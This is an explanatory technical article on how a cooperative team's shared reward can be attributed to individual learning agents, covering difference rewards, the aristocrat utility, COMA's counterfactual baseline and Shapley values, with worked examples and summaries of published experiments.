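# Attributing a team's outcome to individual learning agents: difference rewards, counterfactual baselines and Shapley values

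## What is being divided when a team shares one reward?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to earn one reward together. An agent is any program that observes something and chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot, a traffic signal or a computer game character. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. A cooperative team receives one such number, the global reward, for everything its members did at that moment. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much of the global reward each agent accounts for. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work on how the parts of a system contribute to its success.

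### How a team learns

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes the standard model. At each time step, the world is in a state s, which the agents usually see only in part. Each agent i chooses an action aᵢ based on what it has observed so far. All agents choose at the same time, and the list of their actions is the joint action a. The world then moves to a new state, each agent receives a new observation, and the team receives the global reward R(s, a).

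The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy, usually a neural network, and the policies of all the agents together form the joint policy. One run from start to finish is an episode. The quantity that the team tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

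A good action may raise the reward only many steps later, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policies to estimate the expected return from a state and the agents' actions. During training, the critic can use information that no single agent will have later, such as the true state or every agent's observations and actions. Engineers discard the critic after training, and each agent then acts only on its own observations. Researchers call this centralized training for decentralized execution, and Amato describes it as the most common approach in the field. Credit assignment can therefore use a score that needs data from the whole team, as long as no policy depends on that score after training.

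### Why the global reward does not reveal who earned it

Designers often choose a shared reward for convenience. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a separate reward for each agent can be hard to write down where a single reward for all is trivial. The alternative is a local reward, which depends only on what that agent did. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives the example of agents that take waste to a bin and are each rewarded by the number of items they brought. Local rewards work where contributions can be counted, but agents that each pursue their own reward may settle on behaviour that is not the best for the team.

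Suppose four warehouse robots share one reward. Three of them bring ten parcels each and the fourth stands still, so all four learning algorithms receive the global reward of 30. That number doesn't distinguish the idle robot from the others. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls it "laziness" when badly behaving agents collect positive rewards produced by the good behaviour of others. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) points out that the hard-working agents also receive less than their good actions merit, because the lazy ones lower the total.

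The shared reward still carries some information about each robot's contribution. If the fourth robot starts to carry parcels and the other three continue as before, the reward rises from 30 to 40, and the fourth robot's algorithm can detect the increase. But the other three are also learning and trying new actions, so their output may vary by more than ten parcels from one episode to the next, which can hide the increase. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning agents generally struggle to distinguish their teammates' exploration from randomness in the environment.

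In *All learning is local*, Chang, Ho and Kaelbling compare learning from a shared reward to learning in a large class that is told only how the class did as a whole, rather than with a personal coach who comments on each pupil. They put ten agents in a small grid world and gave each one the sum of all ten agents' personal rewards. The agents could not interfere with each other, so the reward was the only link between them. About half found the best policy early. When the rest found it too, the total rose for reasons unrelated to what the first group was doing. The first group then "unlearned", in the paper's word, its good behaviour, and its performance collapsed.

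How much the dilution costs in the worst case is a question with a mathematical answer, which Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, worked out. Their test problem is about as simple as a team problem can be. Each of n agents acts once and has two possible actions, of which one earns 1 and the other 0, and the global reward is the average over the agents. One trial can therefore produce only n + 1 different rewards, and m trials at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records. A learner that sees nothing else can end up with no more policies than there are records. If chance decides which action is right for each agent, any given policy gets about half of them right, and the probability that it gets nearly all of them right shrinks exponentially with n. The learner needs enough records to make up for that, which gives

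m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1).

When a team shares one reward, the number of trials needed grows almost in proportion to the number of agents. With local rewards, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, under some assumptions about exploration and how many neighbours each agent influences.

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the bound with 100,000 traffic signals that learn from one citywide figure a day, and suggest that such a system may need on the order of 100,000 days. That estimate leaves out the logarithm in the bound. With the logarithm included, the bound guarantees only that the system needs at least about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. The bound holds for any algorithm whose only evidence is the global reward, including one that first trains a critic on it. An algorithm can make better use of that evidence, but on problems like this one it cannot beat the bound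 without another source of information, such as local rewards or a known formula for the reward.

Training can also produce idleness. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. In their experiments, a single learner that controlled both agents fell into this pattern, with one agent active and the other "lazy". Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, note that a team may solve its task without all of its members having learned to cooperate. A high team return is therefore weak evidence about any one agent. Researchers first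 described the problem in small grid worlds, but *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in teams of language models as well.

### A useful training signal can be a false description

People want credit scores either to train agents or to explain a team that has already learned, and a score that works for one purpose may fail at the other. A score used for training replaces or corrects the global reward while the agents learn, and the only test is whether the team ends up performing better. When a score is used as an explanation, it is a claim about the trained team and has to be true.

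An estimated reward can train an agent well and still misstate what the agent earned, as an experiment by Chang and colleagues shows. To handle the noisy global reward, they had each agent treat it as the sum of its own reward for the square it stood on and a slowly drifting remainder due to everyone else. The agent estimated both parts with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noise. In a first test, with one agent and artificial noise, the estimated rewards were all about 4 too low, so squares worth 0 appeared as −4 and the square worth 20 as about 16. The agent still learned the right policy, because subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change the ranking of the actions.

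Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, raise the same difficulty in a form that looks much more like credit. VDN gives each agent a network of its own with output Qᵢ and trains the networks so that the sum of the outputs approximates the expected return of the whole team:

Q(joint history, a) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

Training constrains only the sum of the Qᵢ, so an individual Qᵢ can't be read as agent i's share. Amato notes that each Qᵢ "can be any arbitrary value in the sum". For example, adding 5 to all of one agent's outputs and subtracting 5 from all of another's changes the difference between their apparent shares by 10, but leaves the sum and both agents' preferred actions the same.

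The split can be meaningful in practice. In a game called Fetch, where the team earned 3 points when an agent picked up an item and 5 when an agent delivered it, Sunehag and colleagues plotted the two agents' outputs over time and found that each generally rose before its own agent earned a reward. This is encouraging, but it comes from one plotted game, and the method does not guarantee the same result elsewhere. In *MACIE*, which proposes a tool for explaining trained teams, Weinberg (2025) accordingly classes VDN and its successor QMIX as credit assignment for training and says they do not explain learned behaviour.

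The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, has been used both to train agents and to explain what trained agents contribute. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) uses it to distribute the global reward among agents while they learn. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, apply it to teams that have finished training, and remark that the earlier work aimed at performance rather than explanation. Better learning curves during training are not evidence that the scores accurately measure each agent's contribution to a trained team. Even a perfectly accurate average score for a finished policy doesn't indicate which of the agent's actions a learning algorithm should change.

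### An action, a policy or an episode

Published methods for assigning credit also differ in what they score. Some score a single action, such as how much it mattered that robot B turned left at step 40, given where everyone stood and what the others did. Some score a policy, measuring how much B's trained behaviour adds to the team's return, averaged over many episodes. Others score an episode, measuring how much of the result of one run was due to B.

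An agent's credit can differ depending on whether we score a single action, a whole episode or its policy. A robot with an excellent policy may still make one bad turn, or spend a whole episode stuck behind a fallen shelf and contribute nothing. To score an episode, we must also determine which of an agent's many actions led to the reward, as well as which agent's actions did. The first problem, called temporal credit assignment, exists even for a single agent.

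Heuillet and colleagues write that their method can estimate how much a player adds to the global reward on average, such as 0.6 for Player 1. They say it cannot explain a single episode or justify a particular action, because chance and differing conditions make individual episodes hard to compare.

### Coalitions and stand-ins

To say what an agent contributed, one has to compare the team with some other team. Game theory supplies the vocabulary. A coalition S is a subset of the team whose members act with their own policies while the others are absent or have something else acting in their place. The coalition value v(S) is the expected outcome when exactly the agents in S are active. The marginal contribution of agent i to a coalition that does not yet include it is the change when it joins:

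v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

In the original theory, a player outside the coalition is absent, and the empty coalition earns nothing. A learning environment seldom allows this, because the simulator requires an action from every agent at every step. A stand-in must therefore supply the actions of absent agents. Heuillet and colleagues tried three stand-ins: the action of a randomly chosen teammate, a random action, and no action. Weinberg lets absent agents follow a baseline policy. The choice of stand-in affects every coalition value except that of the full team. It can also affect the amount to be divided. If stand-ins alone would earn 2 points and the full team earns 12, the agents' policies account for 10.

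Suppose three robots, A, B and C, earn 12 points if A works with at least one of the other two, and nothing otherwise. For example, A might have the only lifting arm, while either B or C can steady the load. A robot outside the coalition stands still.

| Coalition S | Coalition value v(S) |
|---|---|
| no robot | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C | 12 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

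An observer of the full team sees only the last row of the table. Assigning credit also requires the other seven rows, which describe teams that did not play. B adds 12 points when it joins A but nothing when it joins A and C, although its policy is the same in both cases. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes writing a global reward as a sum of parts, each of which only a particular subset of agents can earn by acting together. In this example, the parts are 12 points for A with B, 12 points for A with C, and a correction of −12 when all three are present, because B and C do the same job. No part belongs to any robot alone, so the table does not by itself determine how to divide the 12 points.

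Every method of attributing a team's outcome to individual agents requires a choice of comparison. A difference reward compares the global reward with the reward the team would have received if one agent's action had been missing or different. COMA, a training algorithm with a shared critic, compares the estimated return of an agent's action with a counterfactual baseline, which is the expected return if that agent redrew its action from its own policy while the others' actions stayed fixed. The Shapley value compares coalitions with and without the agent and averages the agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble.

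## How does a difference reward measure one agent's contribution?

The difference reward goes back to NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s, where researchers wanted to run large distributed systems, such as packet routers or satellite constellations, without a central controller. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, assumed that each agent would learn to maximize its own reward. The designer then had to choose individual rewards that would lead such agents to a high global reward.

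Their proposal was the Wonderful Life utility, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. To compute it, one takes the record of what happened, resets one agent's part of it to a fixed state, and leaves the rest alone. Wolpert and Tumer called this resetting "clamping". They clamped to zero, which in their main experiment meant that the agent did nothing. Later papers write the same quantity as a difference reward:

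Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Here G is the global reward, z is what all the agents did, z₋ᵢ is what the agents other than i did, and cᵢ is the default that replaces agent i's part. In the warehouse example, removing one of the three working robots would reduce the total from 30 parcels to 20, so that robot receives 30 − 20 = 10. Removing the idle robot would leave the total at 30, so it receives 0.

Clamping holds the other agents' actions fixed instead of simulating how they would have reacted. Wolpert and Tumer count this as a strength, because a designer who has the record and the formula for G can compute the score without knowing how the system behaves over time. The limitation is that if a warehouse robot really were missing, the others might pick up some of its parcels, and the 10-point score doesn't include that effect.

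### Alignment: why a higher individual reward means a higher global reward

Suppose agent i switches from action a to action a′ while all the others keep their actions. Its difference reward changes by

[G(z₋ᵢ, a′) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] − [G(z₋ᵢ, a) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] = G(z₋ᵢ, a′) − G(z₋ᵢ, a).

The default term does not depend on agent i's action, so it cancels when we compare two of the agent's actions. Any change of action that raises Dᵢ therefore raises the global reward G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call an agent's reward "factored" if it and G always move in the same direction when the agent changes its action. Many later authors call such a reward "aligned". Wolpert and Tumer prove that a reward is aligned if and only if it is an increasing function of G when the other agents are held fixed.

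The alignment guarantee covers only an agent's own difference reward when that agent alone changes its action. In the running example, robots A, B and C earn 12 points if A works with at least one of the others. If B stops working, the global reward stays at 12 and B's difference reward stays at 0, but C's rises from 0 to 12 because the team now needs C. Aligned rewards can also leave a team stuck at a bad starting point. If all three robots are idle, none has a reason to start working, because a robot working alone earns nothing.

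### Learnability: less noise from the other agents

The global reward is trivially aligned with itself, so alignment alone is no reason to subtract anything. The reason is noise, which Wolpert and Tumer measure with a ratio they call learnability:

learnability = (average change in i's reward when i's action varies) / (average change in i's reward when the others' actions vary).

As proved above, subtracting the default term doesn't change the numerator, so any gain has to come from a smaller denominator. In the warehouse, the denominator falls to zero. For example, if a second robot brings seven parcels instead of ten, both G(z) and G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ) fall by three, and the first robot's difference reward stays at 10.

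The cancellation is complete there because the robots' contributions add up. When contributions interact, some noise remains. A's difference reward, for example, is 12 when B or C works and 0 when neither does. In some problems, no aligned reward can remove all such noise. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of two agents that choose numbers x and y, with G = x·y. To be free of noise from the second agent, the first agent's reward would have to depend on x alone. But a larger x raises G when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so no reward based only on x can be aligned.

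### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on a variant of economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Every week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. The global reward is the sum over the seven nights. There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week, so the best arrangement puts six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. In a second version, only one night counted towards the global reward.

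The learning algorithm was deliberately primitive. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night, nudged it towards the reward it had just received, and favoured the nights with the highest estimates. The experiment compared three rewards:

- an equal share of the night's value for each visitor;
- the global reward, the same for all agents;
- the difference reward, with "stayed at home" as the default, which for a night with x visitors is x·e^(−x/6) − (x − 1)·e^(−(x−1)/6).

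Teams trained on the global reward reached the optimum, but they took an average over 50 runs of 1,250 weeks when one night counted and 6,500 weeks when all seven did. Teams trained on the difference reward were five times faster in the first case and more than thirty times faster in the second. Equal shares gave poor results that got worse as learning went on. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, a companion report on the same experiment, the seven-night team with the difference reward averaged 13.05. The maximum under the formula is about 13.24.

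The formula also shows why equal shares fail. Under equal shares, a visitor on the overcrowded night in the best arrangement receives almost nothing. If it moved to a night with six visitors, it would receive a seventh of that night's value, about 0.31, so it moves. But its arrival lowers the value of that night from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for the move is about −0.03, and the agent does better to stay.

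An agent can compute its difference reward from the attendance on its own night alone, whereas the global reward requires the attendance on all seven nights. Wolpert and Tumer estimate that the difference reward increases learnability by a factor of about 11 when attendance is spread evenly over the week, but their formula gives about 23 with the experiment's own numbers.

### Effects that reach beyond the agent's own action

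The alignment proof requires that agent i's choice not affect the second term. This was close enough to true in the bar problem, because agents affected one another only through their rewards. Wolpert and Tumer then built a problem where it was false. Each leader had two followers, who had to attend whichever night the leader picked. Suppose a group earns 1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, and the designer clamps only the leader, to night 0. When the leader picks night 1, the second term describes a leader on night 0 with followers on night 1. This combination can never happen, but the formula for G still assigns it a value. If that value is 3, the leader receives 1 − 3 = −2 for picking night 1, the better night, and 0 for picking night 0.

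With reward tables chosen to be as harmful as possible, teams whose leaders had randomly chosen agents in their clamped sets did worse and worse. The remedy was to clamp everything an agent's choice affects, which Wolpert and Tumer call its effect set. From week 500, a program used attendance records to estimate which two agents' attendance was most closely correlated with each agent's, and added those two to that agent's clamped set. Performance then rose quickly to the optimum.

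Tasks with many steps raise the same difficulty. A convenient way to compute a difference reward at each step is to replace only the agent's action at that step. Suppose a robot opens a door at step 1, which lets its teammates earn 10 at step 2. The robot receives 0 at step 1 because the team earns nothing then, and 0 at step 2 because replacing its action at that step doesn't close the door. Yet the team would have earned nothing without the robot.

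### The aristocrat utility

A difference reward needs a default, and the choice can change the score. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, presented a version that avoids choosing one, the aristocrat utility. It subtracts the average global reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the agent's own policy πᵢ:

AUᵢ = G(z) − Σ_b πᵢ(b)·G(z₋ᵢ, b).

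COMA later applied the same averaging to a critic's estimate of the return.

Suppose B and C are working, and A works with probability p and otherwise stands still. The average global reward is 12p, so the aristocrat utility gives A 12 − 12p when it works and −12p when it doesn't. These differ by 12 for any p, so the aristocrat utility is aligned for a fixed policy.

But the policy does not stay fixed while the agent learns, and this creates a self-consistency problem: the policy determines the average, the average determines the rewards, and the rewards determine the next policy. At p = 0.5, A receives 6 for working. At p = 0.9 it receives 1.2 for the same action in the same situation. An algorithm that stores an estimate for each action, like the one in the bar problem, ends up comparing numbers collected under different policies. An algorithm that ranked whole policies by their average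 aristocrat utility would learn nothing at all, because that average is

p·(12 − 12p) + (1 − p)·(−12p) = 0

for every p. The number is also a poor description of a trained agent. Once A has learned to work every time, it receives 0, although the team earns nothing without it.

### The split in the running example

With "stand still" as the default, the difference rewards for the full team are as follows.

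| Robot | Global reward | Global reward without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The three scores happen to add up to the 12 points the team earned, only because one robot is indispensable and the other two duplicate each other. In other teams, the total can be too high or too low. If two robots earn 12 points together and nothing apart, each is indispensable and receives 12, so the scores add up to 24. If the team earns the full 12 whether the robots work together or either works alone, both receive 0.

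In bigger teams, the sum of the agents' difference rewards can be far from the global reward. At the best arrangement in the bar problem, each of the 36 agents on the well-filled nights receives a difference reward of about 0.034, and the other 132 receive almost exactly 0. These rewards add up to about 1.23, while the global reward is 13.24.

This doesn't harm training, but it matters to anyone who reads the scores as shares of the result. B's score of 0 correctly shows that the team would have lost nothing if only B had been absent. The work of B and C still had value, because the team would have lost all 12 points if both had been absent. Agent Importance, a later measure that uses the same leave-one-out comparison to explain teams, has the same property.

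### Where the counterfactual term comes from

The second term, G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ), is a reward that the team never received, so someone has to calculate, simulate or estimate it.

Difference rewards are easiest to calculate in congestion problems, where removing an agent lowers a head count by one. Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested them on a beach version of the bar problem, with 100 agents and six sections of beach. Difference rewards were among the best methods they tested. A 2016 paper by Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko had found them clearly weaker, but Rădulescu and colleagues noticed that its formula subtracted x·e^(−(x−1)/c) instead of (x − 1)·e^(−(x−1)/c), where x is the number of agents on a section and c is the section's capacity. This error makes the reward negative on every occupied section, even for an agent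 whose presence helps. They did not test whether it caused the weaker result.

Another test used a small road network in which 50 agents choose among three routes that share segments. An agent's difference reward is the sum, over the segments of its route, of each segment's reward minus what that reward would be with one traveller fewer. In the harder version of this task, difference rewards reached the optimum. A rival method, in which designers group the roads by hand and penalise crowding within a group, did not reach it with any of the groupings tested.

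If no formula is available, a difference reward can be computed with a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) recounts that in 2007 Tumer and Agogino reran an air traffic simulator once for each agent, and applies the same approach to eight simulated firefighting units. At each step, the program replays the fire's spread without one unit's suppression and credits that unit with the burning it prevented. The replay has to use the same random numbers as the original. When Moghaddasi let them differ, the variance of the scores rose 934-fold and 46.9% of the scores were negative, although suppression in this simulator can never increase burning.

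Moghaddasi then trained teams that differed only in their reward, with eight runs for each reward. The burn score, an average of how long each part of the map burned, was 26.6% with the global reward, 24.7% with a local reward for suppression next to the fire, and 20.9% with difference rewards. The difference reward beat both alternatives in all eight paired runs. This is good evidence that difference rewards improve training, though it comes from one simulator. As in the door example, the difference reward misses delayed effects. Each replay covers a single step, so an agent that clears a strip of ground gets no credit for fire that the strip stops later.

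### Learning the reward function: Dr.Reinforce and after

If there is no formula for the reward and no simulator that can return to an earlier state, an algorithm can learn to predict the reward the team would have received for a different action. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) proposed two algorithms that use the aristocrat utility at each step. Dr.Reinforce uses a known reward function. Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the global reward from the state and the joint action, then uses the predictions to compute the subtracted average. Castellini and colleagues argue that training this network is easier than training a critic, as COMA does. The network learns from rewards the team actually received, while a critic learns partly from its own changing estimates of the future.

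Both algorithms avoid part of the self-consistency problem by using a policy gradient, a method that makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the score that followed it. If the subtracted amount b doesn't depend on the agent's action, its average effect on the update is b times the change in the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the average effect is zero. The subtraction can therefore reduce noise without changing the average direction of learning.

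Castellini and colleagues extend this argument to whole episodes, but the extension has a gap. They score an action by the sum of the difference rewards from that step onward. The averages they subtract at later steps depend on the state, which the earlier action helped to bring about. If the reward function is known and the agents choose independently given the state, each later difference reward also averages to zero over the agent's own later choices, whatever it did before. On average, the update therefore reflects only an action's immediate effect on the reward, and the robot that opened the door would learn nothing from having done so. Their proof that training converges to a local optimum relies on the extended argument, so it does not hold for tasks with delayed effects.

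The method nevertheless did well in the paper's two experiments, both on a 10 × 10 grid with ten runs per setting. In one, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks. In the other, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.Reinforce learned good policies in the rover task at every team size. Dr.ReinforceR matched it with three rovers and fell behind with more, but still beat COMA and the other methods. In the predator task, Dr.ReinforceR stayed close to Dr.Reinforce. With teams of five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the global reward. The learning rates were tuned on teams of three and kept for larger teams, so part of COMA's decline may be due to tuning.

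In the rover task, the reward network's prediction errors on randomly sampled states and actions grew with the size of the team. These errors matter because the subtracted average includes actions the agent seldom takes, for which the network has seen few examples.

Since 2025, researchers have applied the idea to systems built on language models. *TRACER* (2026) uses a learned model in this way inside a single agent, to decide how much material from each tool to keep in the language model's context. A small network predicts the later cost of a decision, and each tool's credit depends on how that prediction would change if the agent had kept the tool's material in full. In teams of language models, returning to an earlier moment can be as simple as restoring the text written so far. Moghaddasi notes that Chen and colleagues (2026) used this to obtain exact counterfactuals and reported gains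 over learned critics. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards each agent according to how the joint result changes when that agent is removed.

Difference rewards have not always helped. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each handle one region of a medical image and another agent combines their findings into a report. Difference rewards for the regional agents gave slightly worse clinical scores than one shared reward. The paper's explanation is that removing one agent's findings gives the combining agent an unfamiliar input, and it may partly compensate for what is missing. The difference then depends on both the value of the missing findings and how well the combining agent copes without them.

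## What does COMA's counterfactual baseline compare, and can it be read as credit?

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) is a training algorithm that uses a critic to estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. It needs neither a reward formula nor a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) for battles in the computer game StarCraft, where a program cannot restore an arbitrary earlier state and replay it. Like the aristocrat utility, COMA needs no default action.

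### How COMA computes the score

The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the expected return if the team takes the joint action a in state s and every agent then follows its current policy. The whole team shares one critic, whose input includes the true state of the game. Training moves each estimate towards a mixture of the rewards that followed and the critic's estimates for later steps.

To score agent i, the algorithm holds the other agents' actions fixed and looks up the critic's estimate for every action that agent i could have taken. It then averages these estimates, weighting each by the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action. This average is the counterfactual baseline. The agent's advantage is the estimate for the action it took, minus the baseline:

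Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b)·Q(s, a₋ᵢ, b).

Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a paper on attribution in reasoning language models, states the general principle that, if the policy stays fixed afterwards, an action's advantage equals the average difference in return between that action and one drawn at random from the same policy.

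COMA's formula is the aristocrat utility with the expected return in place of the immediate reward, so it can capture delayed effects. The robot that opened a door for its teammates earned nothing under a one-step difference reward. An accurate critic would value opening the door at 10 and leaving it shut at 0. If the robot opens the door half the time, the baseline is 5 and the advantage of opening it is 10 − 5 = 5.

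COMA's critic reduces the computation needed by taking the other agents' actions as inputs and having one output for each action of the agent it is scoring. For five agents with ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, while a network with one output for every joint action would need 100,000. One forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output) gives all the values in that agent's formula, and the program can process all the agents as a single batch. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the program can estimate the average from a random sample of alternatives.

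### Why the baseline leaves the average update unchanged

COMA changes agent i's policy in proportion to Aᵢ·∇log πᵢ(aᵢ), where ∇ stands for the gradient, the rate of change with respect to the policy network's parameters. Foerster and colleagues prove that the baseline contributes nothing to this update on average. Write Bᵢ for the baseline, and fix the state and the other agents' actions. Averaged over agent i's own choice, the baseline's part of the update is

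Σ_b πᵢ(b)·∇log πᵢ(b)·Bᵢ = Bᵢ·Σ_b ∇πᵢ(b) = Bᵢ·∇1 = 0.

This is the argument already given for policy gradients, and its first step uses the identity π·∇log π = ∇π. The argument also requires the agents to choose independently, given what each has observed.

Once the baseline drops out, the average update is the same as for a single learner that controls the whole team through these separate policies. Foerster and colleagues can therefore use an existing proof that such a learner converges to a local optimum. That proof assumes, among other things, that the critic learns sufficiently faster than the policies and has a suitable form. The problem with Dr.Reinforce's proof is that earlier actions affect the averages subtracted later. COMA avoids this because it subtracts only one baseline, for the current step, and agent i's current action cannot affect it.

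Since the average update stays the same, the counterfactual baseline can help only by making the updates less noisy. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both lift a load and nothing otherwise, and each lifts half the time. An ordinary baseline is the expected return in that state, which is 2.5 here whatever the agents do. The table compares one agent's advantage under the two baselines.

| What happens | Return | Advantage with the ordinary baseline | Advantage with COMA's baseline |
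|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Only this agent lifts | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Only the partner lifts | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Neither lifts | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

When the partner stands still, nothing this agent does can help, so COMA gives it a score of 0. The ordinary baseline penalises it even if it lifted. Averaged over the partner's choices, lifting scores 5 points more than not lifting under both baselines, so the average update towards lifting is the same, but its variance is half as large with COMA.

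### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four battles between equal teams: three marines, five marines, five wraiths (flying units), and a mixed team of two dragoons and three zealots. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as ranged units could shoot. All agents received the same reward, the damage their team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning.

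The most informative comparison was with a variant that also had a central critic for joint actions but subtracted an ordinary baseline. The researchers ran 35 independent trials of each method. The table gives average win rates at the end of training, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the two learning methods. The script is a simple hand-written rule that makes units advance and attack one enemy at a time, with the same limited view.

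| Battle | Ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 | 63 |

COMA had the higher average in all four battles, and Foerster and colleagues write that it "strictly dominates" the variant. The intervals overlap in three of the four, so the evidence for each battle on its own is weaker than that phrase suggests. COMA also did better than independently learning agents and another variant whose critic estimated only state values. In the mixed battle, however, the script won more often than the average COMA team, and the best COMA team won only 65% of the time.

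### Later benchmarks and descendants

COMA later lost its lead to QMIX, which combines the outputs of each agent's separate value network into an estimate for the team. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the two on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, by then a standard set of test battles. QMIX learned faster and reached better results.

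*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives win rates for three of these battles, over five runs per method. COMA's best win rates were 34%, 81% and 0%. The 34% had a confidence interval of ±41 points, so COMA's runs differed greatly in that battle. MAPPO, which has a central critic and limits how far each update can move a policy, reached 100%, 96% and 68%. MAA2C, a simpler method with a central critic and an ordinary baseline, reached 100%, 99% and 0%. The results show that a method without a counterfactual baseline could do much better than COMA, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the baseline may not have caused COMA's weaker results.

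The wildfire experiments by Moghaddasi come closer to isolating the effect of the score. They used MAPPO throughout and replaced its usual advantage with one from a COMA-style critic. The burn score was 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward and much worse than with difference rewards. In half of the runs with the COMA-style critic, the policy had become so extreme that a cap on the network's outputs stopped it from learning further. Removing the cap did not help. In a new set of runs without it, the burn score was 27.3% with the COMA-style critic and 26.6% with the shared reward. Amato calls COMA "very influential" but says it is no longer widely used because newer methods tend to outperform it.

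Researchers still build on the baseline itself:

- *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* redraws the actions of several agents at once. It mixes three baselines, which redraw one agent, the whole team, or a group whose behaviour appears closely related.
- *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) adapts the idea to MAPPO, whose critic values states rather than actions. It constructs the state that a different action would have led to one step later and has the critic evaluate that.
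- *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent a separate score for each of the team's objectives, and estimates the baseline from sampled actions.
- *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same averaging to an agent's influence. It compares the direct change due to an agent's action with the change to expect under that agent's policy.

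### Why a fully trained agent scores zero

Because the advantage is specific to one agent and holds the others fixed, it is tempting to read it as that agent's share of the result. That fails for the same reason as with the aristocrat utility. In the lifting example, if an agent lifts with probability p and both agents have just lifted, its advantage is

10 − [p·10 + (1 − p)·0] = 10·(1 − p).

| How often the agent lifts | Its advantage when both lift | Return lost if it had not lifted |
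|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

The agent is equally necessary in every row. Its advantage falls because COMA compares lifting with what the agent usually does, which is increasingly to lift, instead of with the agent's absence. This is useful during training, because an agent that already lifts every time has nothing left to learn here. Foerster and colleagues say the shrinking updates make COMA's training more stable. They also kept a small amount of random exploration in their policies, which in a two-action example like this one would cap the probability of lifting at 99%, where the advantage is 0.1.

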